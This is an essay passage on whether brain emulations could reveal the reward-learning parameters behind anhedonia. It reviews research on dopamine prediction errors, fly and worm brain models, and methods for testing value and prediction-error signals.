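Defenders of the prediction-error theory also have evidence. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice to expect a reward after a cue and then added extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another cue signaled the extra rewards, neither response changed.

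The retrospective theory seems to predict a weaker response in both cases. If half of all rewards are extra, the original cue precedes only half of the rewards, whether or not a second cue announces the extra ones. Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference. Unannounced rewards lead the mouse to expect some reward even between trials, so the original cue raises its expectation by less. If the background expectation rises from 0 to 0.4 and the cue still predicts a reward of 1, the error at the cue falls from 1 to 0.6. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, the background expectation can stay near 0.

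*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, argues that this conclusion is premature. Mice may come to treat two cues as similar because both precede the same reward. If so, every reward in the second condition would still follow a cue of the same kind, and this broader association could protect the response to the original cue. The explanation is plausible, but it needs an extra assumption about how mice group the cues. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024) also supports the retrospective account. The researchers taught rats that two cues led to two different foods, then also gave one of the foods without a cue. A model of causal learning matched the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement-learning model did.

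The dispute between the two theories is unresolved, and it affects what a researcher should look for in an emulation. Under the retrospective theory, a weak dopamine response to a cue might mean that the brain has not identified the cue as a cause of reward. The signal would then contain no prediction error that ρ or a gain could change.

### Dopamine as the learning rate itself

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) raise a different challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*. They accept that prediction errors drive learning but question whether dopamine carries them. They propose that dopamine determines how much an animal learns from a trial, while another signal determines the direction in which its behaviour changes. Dopamine would then be closer to the learning rate ε than to the prediction error δ.

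In one experiment, thirsty mice learned that a tone was followed by sweetened water. The mice received the water whatever they did, but they could collect it faster if they started licking beforehand. Mice with larger dopamine responses to the first hundred rewards later licked less in preparation (r = −0.85) and collected the water more slowly. The sample was only nine mice, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if a larger dopamine response simply meant that a mouse learned more from each reward. A researcher who treated a small dopamine response to reward as a sign of anhedonia would have classified the mice that later learned best as anhedonic.

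To test the theory directly, the team used light to roughly double the dopamine response to water. For some mice, they did this only on trials in which the mouse had licked in advance, and for others, only on trials in which it had not. If dopamine reinforced whatever the mouse had just done, the first group should have licked more than the second, but it licked less.

Coddington and colleagues explain this with an error defined as the difference between how quickly the mouse collects the water and how quickly it expected to. A mouse that licks in advance is close to its best possible time, so random variation usually makes the result worse than expected, while a mouse that doesn't has more room to do better than expected. If extra dopamine makes the mouse learn more from each trial, it should amplify mostly worse-than-expected results in mice that lick in advance and mostly better-than-expected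 results in mice that don't.

The strength of the stimulation also mattered. When the team stimulated the neurons for longer and at higher power, licking increased, as it would if dopamine carried a positive error. In a separate experiment, mice did not learn to produce dopamine in response to a light when the stimulation was about the size of a natural reward response, but they did when it was several times larger. Many earlier experiments used strong stimulation, so they may show what dopamine neurons can do under unusual conditions more than what they do after an ordinary reward. The new experiments used small groups of four to ten mice and tested only one simple task.

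In the standard theory, a weak burst could reflect low ρ, low gain or a high expectation. If Coddington and colleagues are right, the same burst means the animal will learn less from the trial, even if it values the water as much as ever and the error signal is normal.

### Different neurons and different timescales

Both theories are also harder to apply because dopamine neurons do not all signal the same thing. In the experiment by Coddington and colleagues, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens responded to water from the start, while dopamine in the dorsal striatum began to respond only with further training. Kutlu (2022) found that new but meaningless stimuli also cause dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens, and that this response fades as the mouse gets used to them. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues,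 2025), rats learned that one neutral cue followed another before either was linked to food. Dopamine in both parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting rewards.

Experiments that stimulate dopamine neurons support this broader role. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated these neurons in rats that were learning relationships between events. The rats learned which events went together, including events without any reward, but the earlier cues did not become valuable in themselves.

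These findings suggest a way to distinguish low ρ from low gain. If the brain values rewards less (low ρ), dopamine signals for prediction errors about food or money should shrink, while signals for errors about neutral cues stay normal. If dopamine neurons signal every error too weakly (low gain), both should shrink. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of signal in depression.

Dopamine also has a background, or tonic, level that changes more slowly than the bursts. Huys and colleagues link this level to energy and the speed of action, and think it probably contributes to the slowed movements of severe, melancholic depression. The basic learning model describes only choices, so it would miss this slowing. Huys and colleagues have also suggested that stress raises the background level and so weakens the bursts, which would slow learning.

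Even bursts and background can be hard to separate, because dopamine sometimes rises gradually as a reward approaches. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) saw these ramps in mice only when the gaps between trials were short relative to the trials themselves. A researcher who measured "the dopamine response" in an emulation would therefore have to choose a brain region, a time window and a schedule of trials, and each choice could change the result.

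### Scans of prediction errors in depression

Scans of people with depression are also uncertain evidence about dopamine, because most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* cites a study in which the fMRI response to reward in the ventral striatum correlated with dopamine release, measured with a radioactive tracer. But *Chemogenetic inhibition of dopaminergic neurons reduces stimulus-induced dopamine release* found that during repeated brain stimulation in rats, larger fMRI responses in the nucleus accumbens went with less dopamine. The researchers concluded that the amount of dopamine released does not directly determine the size of the fMRI response. The scans may instead reflect the activity of other neurons in the area.

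Robinson and Chase reviewed 13 studies that used a popular reward task with depressed people or similar groups. In this task, a cue shows how much money is at stake, and participants usually have to press a button quickly to win it. Five of the studies found a weaker response in the ventral striatum while participants waited for a possible reward, although one of these found it only for large rewards and on one side of the brain. Four others looked for this difference and did not find it. Four found a weaker response to the outcome, in various parts of the striatum. One found a stronger response than normal during the wait, in people who had recovered from depression.

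Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks, which offered between one penny and five dollars and had different chances of winning. Patients with the same diagnosis also differ, since a person can meet the criteria for depression through low mood without having anhedonia, and some patients take medication that may affect the signal. Ventral striatum responses correlate with IQ in healthy people, so a group that finds the task harder might have a weaker response for reasons unrelated to reward.

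Researchers can look for δ, the prediction error, directly by fitting a learning model to the scans. Robinson and Chase cite several studies that found weaker prediction-error signals in depression. In one, Kumar and colleagues used temporal-difference learning to model these signals at both the cue and the outcome. But Rutledge and colleagues found normal signals in moderate depression, using a task that required no learning.

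Even a perfect measurement of δ would leave several explanations open. Suppose a surprising cue leads to a reward half the time. The table shows the signals the equations predict once learning has settled, starting with a healthy learner with ρ = 1. The last two rows describe learners who value the reward normally but have the wrong expectation.

| Learner | Stored expectation | Signal at cue | Signal at reward | Signal when no reward comes |
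|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| ρ halved | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gain halved | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Expects too little | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Expects too much | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

A study that measured only the response to reward would find the same weak signal of 0.25 in all three learners. Measuring the response to the cue as well would identify the learner who expects too much. Low ρ and low gain would still look identical, because they differ only in the brain's stored expectation.

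The fourth row may describe some real patients. In one of the 13 studies in the review, Stringaris and colleagues found that adolescents with mild depressive symptoms had a weaker response than healthy adolescents while waiting for a reward but a stronger one when they received it. We would expect this pattern from people who doubt they will win. A low ρ can't easily explain it, because it should weaken both responses.

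Two other studies found responses of normal size in people with depression. In healthy people, a stronger response to the cue went with a weaker response to the outcome, as it should if the brain subtracts what it expected from what it received, but people with depression showed no such relationship. Robinson and Chase say the reason is unclear. The expectation may have too little influence on the dopamine neurons, but a model that describes the patients poorly could produce the same result.

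### The fly's mushroom body

Fruit flies learn about rewards with a much smaller circuit, the mushroom body, which researchers have mapped down to individual synapses. Each side of the brain has roughly 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, and an odour activates a small fraction of them. The Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons, some of which encourage the fly to approach the odour and others to avoid it. Dopamine neurons divide these connections into 15 compartments. One group of dopamine neurons responds mostly to rewards such as sugar, and another mostly to punishments such as electric shocks.

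When a fly tastes sugar while smelling an odour, the reward neurons release dopamine onto the connections of the active Kenyon cells. This usually weakens the connections. The output neurons in those compartments mostly encourage avoidance, so the fly becomes more attracted to the odour. For example, if approach and avoidance each start with a strength of 10, the fly is indifferent. If sugar reduces avoidance to 6, approach is stronger by 4.

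All of the parameters have plausible counterparts here. How strongly sugar activates the reward neurons resembles ρ, how much a given release of dopamine weakens a connection resembles ε, and how consistently the stronger side wins resembles β. But even in this small circuit, the match is not one to one. Sweetness and nutritional value activate partly different dopamine neurons, so sugar may have more than one ρ. A well-fed fly that has learned to associate an odour with sugar also often ignores the odour until it is hungry again, and some of the neurons that suppress its response are dopamine neurons of the kind that also drive avoidance learning. A change in those neurons could affect both what a fly learns and whether it acts on what it has already learned.

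Flies resemble mammals in the basic mechanism, since in both, dopamine changes the connections through which a sensory signal influences behaviour. The comparison is weaker for prediction errors. Flies mostly use separate neurons for reward and punishment and learn largely by weakening connections, whereas in the standard mammalian theory the same neurons become more active for good surprises and less active for bad ones. There is also less evidence that a fly's dopamine neurons subtract the expected reward from the reward received. If they simply respond to sugar, the circuit has a teaching signal but no prediction error (δ), and a model that includes δ could fit the fly's choices without describing how it learns.

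### Translating mechanisms into parameters

The basic learning rule makes it possible to work out what a physical change would do to the fitted parameters. On each trial, the rule adds ερr to the expectation and removes εQ. We can write this more generally as

new Q = Q + Gr − LQ

where G is the amount that a reward adds and L is the fraction of the expectation that disappears. If a researcher fits the usual model to this learner, the fitted ε will equal L and the fitted ρ will equal G/L. This is exact for an option that the learner takes on every trial.

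The table starts with a learner whose ρ is 1 and whose ε is 0.2, then changes the brain in different ways.

| Physical change | G | L | Fitted ε | Fitted ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Reward signal to dopamine neurons halved | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Dopamine per spike halved | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Expectation signal to dopamine neurons halved | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
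| Synapses lose an extra 5% per trial | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Dopamine per spike halved, with the extra 5% loss | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Only the second and third rows fit the usual division, in which a valuation problem lowers ρ and a dopamine problem lowers ε. In the fourth row, one fault halves the learning rate and doubles the apparent reward sensitivity. In the last two rows, the synapses slowly lose what they have learned. Halving the dopamine in that brain lowers ε from 0.25 to 0.15, but it also lowers ρ from 0.80 to 0.67, because each reward now adds too little to offset the loss.

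Dopamine may also affect the choice itself. *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* connects striatal dopamine with how much actions vary, and cites an experiment in which people's learning rates and the variability of their movements rose together when the situation became less certain. Suppose less sensitive dopamine receptors halve ε and also reduce β from 4 to 3. Fitting a model that fixes β at 1, as "Belief" does, would yield an estimate of ρ that fell from 4 to 3. The person would seem to care less about rewards, although the fault lies in neither the pleasure of the reward nor the value the brain gives it.

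Different problems that need different treatments can also produce the same fitted value. Two patients could both have a ρ of 0.67, one because the reward signal reaching the dopamine neurons is weak, and the other because of the combination in the last row. A drug that doubled the dopamine released per spike would raise the second patient's ρ to 0.80. The first patient would learn faster, but their ρ would stay at 0.67.

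## What current brain emulations contain

Reward sensitivity (ρ) and the learning rate (ε) describe how a brain changes after rewards, so an emulation can have counterparts to them only if it changes too. For ε, experience has to alter the synapses or some other store of expectations. For ρ, a reward signal has to drive that change, and for prediction-error gain, dopamine or something like it has to carry the signal. A low baseline mood would need a state that outlasts recent events. The best-known brain models have few of these features.

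In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) propose scales for comparing brain models. The plasticity scale runs from a completely static network to one in which connections grow and disappear, and the neuromodulation scale runs from no modulators to several that interact. They find that most models still lack neuromodulation. Under the minimum requirements in their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a model can lack both plasticity and neuromodulation and still qualify as an emulation. It needs nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and timing as fine as that of the neurons' spikes.

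### The fly brain model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of the adult fruit fly's brain from its connectome. It has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if the upstream neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. Between spikes, both variables drift back to rest:

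dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

The neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest, and then resets. If an excitatory neuron has 100 synapses onto another, one spike raises g by 27.5 millivolts, which lifts the second neuron's voltage by about 4.3 millivolts at most. One spike is too little to make the second neuron fire, but two in quick succession would be enough. A tenth of a second after a single spike, only about 1% of the voltage rise remains.

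The number of synapses never changes, and all neurons are silent until the researcher stimulates some of them. Each run lasts one simulated second. A loop of neurons that kept one another firing could hold information for longer, and Shiu and colleagues mention a similar model that reproduced the circuit behind the fly's internal compass. But they say their own model leaves out internal state, so it has no equivalent of hunger or mood.

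Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain includes dopamine neurons. About 7% of the neurons in the connectome probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, an insect relative of noradrenaline. The model represents them all as ordinary excitatory neurons, so a spike in a dopamine neuron briefly raises the voltage of the neurons it reaches and does nothing else. The model has no rule for changing connections, so dopamine cannot drive learning as it does in a living fly.

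Of the 613 neurons that responded when the team simulated four kinds of taste, about a dozen were probably dopamine neurons. A burst recorded from them during simulated feeding would not be a prediction error (δ), because the model has no learned expectation to subtract. The tenth taste of sugar should therefore produce the same burst as the first, apart from random variation. The neurons also can't signal a worse-than-expected reward by firing less, because they are already silent at rest.

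### Sugar and the feeding motor neuron

The model's response to sugar is its closest equivalent to a reward response. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. In the model, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at rates from 10 to 200 times a second, and MN9 fired faster as those rates increased.

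This makes it easy to measure a stimulus-response gain. If MN9 fires 60 times a second when the sugar neurons fire 100 times a second, the gain is 0.6. An altered copy of the brain with a gain of 0.3 would respond half as strongly to the same sugar. That looks like anhedonia in the loose sense of a reduced response to reward.

However, the gain differs from ρ, which describes how rewards affect later behaviour. Suppose a learner with ε = 0.2 smells an odour ten times, each time followed by sugar. With ρ = 1, its expectation on smelling the odour rises from 0 to 0.89, and with ρ = 0.5 it rises to 0.45. The two learners should respond differently to the odour alone. In the fly model, ten pairings leave the response to the odour unchanged, whether the gain is 0.6 or 0.3.

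The problem also appears in the more general learning rule, new Q = Q + Gr − LQ. If synapses are fixed and nothing else stores an expectation, a reward adds nothing (G = 0) and nothing fades (L = 0), so reward sensitivity, G/L, becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Calling ε zero would be misleading, because a learner with a learning rate of zero still calculates a prediction error but doesn't update on it, whereas this model calculates no error. It would also suggest that the fly has a severe learning problem, when the builders left learning out of the model.

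The gain also depends partly on the strength of a single synapse, the model's one free parameter. The modellers set it so that MN9 fired at roughly 80% of its maximum when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second. When they reduced it by 30%, the water-sensing neurons became significantly less able to activate MN9. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the fly had lost interest in water, although the researchers had changed one setting for the whole brain.

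Hunger creates a similar difficulty. Earlier experiments by members of the team suggest that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to. The model has no hunger, so a researcher who wanted to simulate a hungry fly could only make the sugar-sensing neurons fire faster.

A researcher could measure something like inverse temperature (β) by giving the model sugar and a bitter taste together and counting how often MN9 fires. The result would vary between runs because the stimulated neurons fire at random times. The rest of the network follows fixed rules, so the measured β would reflect randomness that the researchers put in.

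### How well the fly model works

The model is much better at predicting how signals travel from the senses to the muscles, which is what its builders designed it for. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connections, but in only one of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths. Of the 164 predictions the team could compare with experiments, 91% were correct.

That figure makes the model look a little better than it is. Many of the predictions come from a test in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for the proboscis to move. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it, as did 4 of the other 95. Always predicting no movement would have been right 87% of the time, compared with about 95% for the model. Without this test, the model's overall accuracy is 84%.

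One of the failed predictions suggests that the missing chemistry matters even for a simple feeding response. Flies need neurons called Usnea to start feeding on sugar, but the model predicted that silencing them would make no difference. The team suspected that Usnea neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model does not include. When the team blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in only these neurons, the effect on feeding was similar to that of silencing the neurons.

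### The embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly controlled partly by this brain model. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then carries on and eats. The company's account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), puts the brain at about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

The program alternates between simulating the brain and the body in steps of 15 milliseconds. When the fly touches virtual food, the program activates its taste neurons and the brain model calculates the response. The program then turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body. MN9 triggers feeding, a neuron called oDN1 sets forward speed, and two others control steering. A physics simulator then moves the body, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

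Eon Systems writes that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing" from the brain model, although the video makes it easy to imagine that the fly wants the food. The company also points out that a living fly's response to the same stimulus depends on hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience. If nothing in the simulated brain registers a meal, the simulated fly should be just as ready to eat after a hundred meals as it was at the start.

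The body adds new ways to misread the fly's behaviour. Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. Suppose its program turns 100 spikes a second from oDN1 into a speed of 10 millimetres a second. If someone halved that conversion rate, the fly would take about twice as long to reach the food. A researcher who measured 'wanting' by walking speed would conclude that the fly was less motivated, although nobody had altered its brain.

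### What the body can hide

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the body can also hide faults in the brain model. The body comes with routines for walking, balancing and grooming, so it can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation thinks even a random number generator could produce something that looked like fly behaviour. The virtual environment is also so simple that the fly may have only one thing to do at each moment. Reaching the food is therefore weak evidence that the brain model works as a fly's brain does.

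The foundation wants researchers to compare the model's activity with recordings from living flies, when the fly is performing a task and when it isn't. The published brain model would fail the second comparison, because its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has simulated a whole fly brain with its normal spontaneous activity. Spontaneous activity matters for mood because a mood should persist when nothing in particular is happening.

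Eon Systems concedes much of this. It says that its simulated fly walks using controllers trained to imitate real flies, and that the system uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 output neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. The simulated visual activity has so little effect on behaviour that the company calls it "decorative". It compares its approach to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. It describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration, and says the results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

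The two accounts differ most from the earlier publicity. According to the foundation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the company had published code for the brain model but not for the new part, its connection to the body.

The foundation's criticism is strongest for walking, because the controllers supply most of the skill. It is weaker for feeding, because Shiu and colleagues tested that part of the brain model against living flies, and shuffling its connections nearly always stopped it from working. But they tested which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, and a model can predict this correctly without representing how much the food is worth to the fly.

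Few of the people assessing this work are entirely independent. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model, is on the Eon team, owns shares in the company and co-wrote the 2025 report. The Carboncopies Foundation is developing its own challenge for testing brain emulations.

### Worm models

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but it can learn to approach smells it associates with food, which models of the worm do not yet reproduce. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, simulates the worm's neurons and body and can produce basic crawling. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, and that learning remains a future goal.

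BAAIWorm (2024) sends signals in both directions between brain and body. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. A researcher could measure how strongly the worm turns towards the chemical, but this would be another stimulus-response gain. The builders used an optimisation procedure to adjust the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms. Such procedures often have a learning rate, but it controls how quickly the software adjusts the model before the simulated worm starts moving and is unrelated to ε.

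| System | Response to food or an attractant | Plasticity | Neuromodulation | Lasting internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain model | Sugar activates MN9 | None | Dopamine only excites other neurons | None modelled |
| Embodied fly | Approaches food and feeds | Largely missing | Uses the fly brain model | Largely missing |
| OpenWorm | Not yet reproduced | Learning is a future goal | No neuropeptides | None described |
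| BAAIWorm | Moves towards an attractant | None described | No neuropeptides | None described |

The missing neuropeptides may be a serious gap in the worm models. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them, and they act over seconds to hours, so some could help maintain a state that outlasts a single event. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on 23,433 pairs of neurons in which signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

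### Mouse brains and newer fly maps

A mouse would be a better subject for research on depression. The Decoder reports that Eon Systems plans to emulate the mouse brain's 70 million neurons within two years. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which is about 0.2% of the brain and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe mouse brain emulation as still at the proof-of-concept stage. Modellers have built detailed circuits of mouse cortex, but used algorithms to infer many of the connections instead of copying them from a particular animal.

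Simulating more of the cortex would not be enough for anhedonia. A model of the cortex alone, however large or accurate, contains neither the midbrain's dopamine neurons nor the synapses in the striatum. Its builders could add an artificial dopamine signal, but they would have to decide how strongly it responds to reward.

A newer fly connectome, published in *Nature* in June 2026, maps a female fly's brain and nerve cord and their links to the rest of the body. It could help modellers replace some of the hand-made connections between brain and body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the researchers estimated that sensory neurons mostly influence the muscles and organs in their own part of the body. Those in the throat, for example, most strongly influence the throat's motor neurons. If feeding works largely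 through such local loops, the path from sugar to MN9 may be closer to a reflex than to a judgement of what the sugar is worth. However, the influence estimates come from simulating how signals spread through the map, and researchers still have to test them in living flies.

### Why learning is hard to add

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. It identifies experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. This is especially true of learning, because simulation software can already run rules that strengthen or weaken synapses according to their recent activity, but researchers have to measure those rules in the animal.

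A connectome cannot provide computational measures of anhedonia. To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain, slice it and photograph the slices with an electron microscope, which records the wiring at a single moment. The images do not directly show dopamine release, receptor sensitivity or the size of synaptic changes, so the learning rate remains unknown.

Current brain emulations might preserve some of what the animal had learned, if learning changed the number or size of its synapses. The fly model would keep only changes in number, because it gives every synapse the same strength. If a fly had learned to like an odour because existing synapses weakened, the model would not contain that memory.

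Modellers could still add a learning rule with plausible guesses for the missing values. The emulated fly might then learn to approach an odour paired with sugar, and a researcher could measure its ε. But unless the guesses were based on measurements of the original fly, the measured ε would mostly reflect the modellers' choices.

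## Finding and testing a parameter inside an emulation

Current emulations cannot learn from reward, but a later one might. Researchers could then emulate a mouse that showed anhedonia, using learning rules measured in living mice, and try to find out whether its reward sensitivity (ρ) is low and, if so, which part of the brain is responsible. No one has done this, but methods already used on animals, people and simulated learners suggest a procedure.

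The researchers would fit a learning model to the emulated mouse's choices, then search for neurons whose activity tracks the model's variables. If they found activity that might encode the prediction error (δ), they would test whether it behaves as a prediction error must. They would then alter the suspected mechanism, check that only the expected parameter changes, and compare the results with recordings from real mice.

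### Measuring choices from a saved state

A living mouse makes one choice per trial, so researchers must infer how strongly it preferred the option it chose from many other trials, during which its expectations were changing. They can save an emulated mouse's state just before a choice and run it from there 100,000 times with different random noise in the neurons. If it chooses option A in 77% of the runs, the log odds are ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.21. Under the softmax rule, this equals β(Q_A − Q_B) at that moment, with a margin of error of about 0.015.

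Copies of the same saved state can also show how much the mouse learns from a reward. The researchers start two copies just after the mouse has chosen A, and reward only one of them. In the basic model, the reward adds ερ to Q_A, so the copies' log odds differ by βερ. If the researchers then offer both copies only A and give them the same outcomes, the difference should shrink by the fraction ε on every trial.

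Suppose the difference is 0.60 at first, then 0.48, then 0.384. Each number is 80% of the one before, so ε is 0.2, and βρ is 0.60/0.2 = 3. If the differences did not shrink by a constant fraction, no single learning rate would describe this mouse, even if the model fitted its choices well.

However, this method cannot separate β from ρ, and it does not show where in the brain either lies. Any random noise the researchers had to add would also affect β.

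### False value neurons

To find where the brain stores its expectations, researchers usually use the fitted model to calculate Q for each trial, then look for neurons whose firing rises or falls with it. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that this method can identify neurons as representing value when they do not.

They simulated a learner that chose between two actions, whose chances of reward changed from one block of trials to the next. They also simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The standard test classified 42% of these as value neurons, meaning that their firing seemed to follow the value of exactly one action, when chance should have produced just under 10%. The test also detected 42% of simulated neurons that really did follow a value.

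The same problem occurred with real neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with the values from their simulated learner. The animals had never done the simulated task, but the test classified 36% of the monkey's neurons and 23% of the rats' as value neurons.

The false results arise because values and firing rates both change slowly. If a neuron happens to fire faster in the second half of a session, when one action is also rewarded more, its firing rate will correlate with that action's value over hundreds of trials. The standard test treats each trial as independent evidence, although together the trials are closer to a single coincidence.

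Longer sessions do not make false value neurons less common. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, these neurons were as common as before. If neurons' activity drifts at random, more trials should produce even more false value neurons, because a smaller correlation is then enough to reach significance. Running an emulation for a million trials could therefore make the problem worse.

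One solution is to compare each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and from other sessions, since a real value neuron should match its own session best. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, and the proportion classified as value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. They concluded that the existing evidence for value neurons in the striatum was inadequate, not that the striatum has none.

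Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, responded by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats. Under the same strict test, value neurons were still more common than chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. They also argue that the test may be too strict for their data, because the better option changed sides with every new block and the values in one session therefore often resembled those in another. So value signals probably exist, but the usual methods overestimate how many neurons carry them.

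With an emulation, researchers could solve this more cleanly by starting 1,000 copies from one saved state, giving each its own random sequence of rewards, and comparing them all on trial 50. Drift caused by the passage of time would be much the same in every copy, so it could not produce a correlation with value. Each copy would also count as one independent observation, as the standard test requires.

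### Formal tests for a prediction error

Neurons that seem to signal the prediction error need a different test, because several other quantities rise and fall with it. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, Caplin and Dean used the design of a published brain-scanning experiment to calculate three signals: the reward itself and the prediction errors from two different learning rules. The three signals were almost the same, so a brain region that followed the reward alone would also have seemed to follow the prediction error.

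Caplin and Dean, who are economists, propose three conditions that any prediction-error signal must meet, regardless of how much the learner values each reward or how it forms its expectations. For a mouse that sees a cue showing how likely it is to get juice, the conditions are:

- If juice produces a larger signal than no juice after one cue, it must do so after every cue that allows both outcomes.
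- If juice produces a larger signal after one cue than after another, the absence of juice must also produce a larger signal after the first cue.
- When the mouse is certain of the outcome, the signal must be the same whether the outcome is juice or no juice.

The table shows three signals that neurons might carry in a mouse that values the juice at 1. Surprise here is 1 minus the probability of what happened.

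| Chance of juice | Outcome | Prediction error | Reward | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Juice | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 75% | Juice | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 25% | No juice | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | No juice | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 100% | Juice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0% | No juice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the prediction error meets all three conditions. The reward signal fails the third because juice that the mouse fully expected still produces a signal of 1. The surprise signal fails the first because juice produces a larger signal than no juice after the 25% cue but a smaller one after the 75% cue, and it fails the second for a similar reason.

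With only two possible outcomes, any signal that meets these conditions can be described as a prediction error for some set of rewards and expectations. With more outcomes, the signal must meet further conditions.

Caplin and Dean describe an experiment that applied the test to people, who won or lost $5 with known probabilities while in a scanner. Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, used the conditions to test the whole class of prediction-error models on brain activity. They found that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex met the conditions, but activity in the anterior insula did not, so the test can rule regions out. Hart, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic Dopamine Release in the Rat Nucleus Accumbens Symmetrically Encodes a Reward Prediction Error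 Term*, then tested dopamine release itself in rats and found that it also met the conditions.

Researchers still use this approach. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* favors it over regression on a fitted model, partly because the response to a prediction error may not be proportional to the error, and partly because different learning models give highly correlated errors. *Attenuation of dopamine-modulated prefrontal value signals underlies probabilistic reward learning deficits* uses a simpler check. It estimates the effects of reward and expectation separately, and these should have opposite signs in a prediction-error signal.

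The researchers could start the emulation from the same saved state for every cue and outcome, so no test changed what the mouse expected in the next one.

The conditions cannot show why an error signal is weak. Halving every number in the prediction-error column would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so a brain with a low ρ or a low prediction-error gain would still meet them. Meeting the conditions also doesn't show that the brain learns from the signal, which the researchers can only test by changing the signal.

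### Changing the suspected mechanism

Suppose the emulated mouse has a βρ of 3 and a learning rate ε of 0.2, while a healthy emulated mouse has a βρ of 6 and the same ε. The researchers suspect that the low βρ comes from the synapses that carry reward signals to the dopamine neurons. If they are right, and the signal grows in proportion to the strength of these synapses, making them 50% stronger should raise βρ to 4.5, and doubling their strength should raise it to 6. The learning rate should stay at 0.2. If it rises to 0.3, either the synapses also have another function or the model is wrong.

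A task with losses would provide another check, because sensitivity to punishment should not change unless punishments reach the brain through the same synapses. The researchers should also make equally large changes to randomly chosen synapses. Almost any disturbance might affect learning, so a change in βρ means little unless the random changes fail to produce it.

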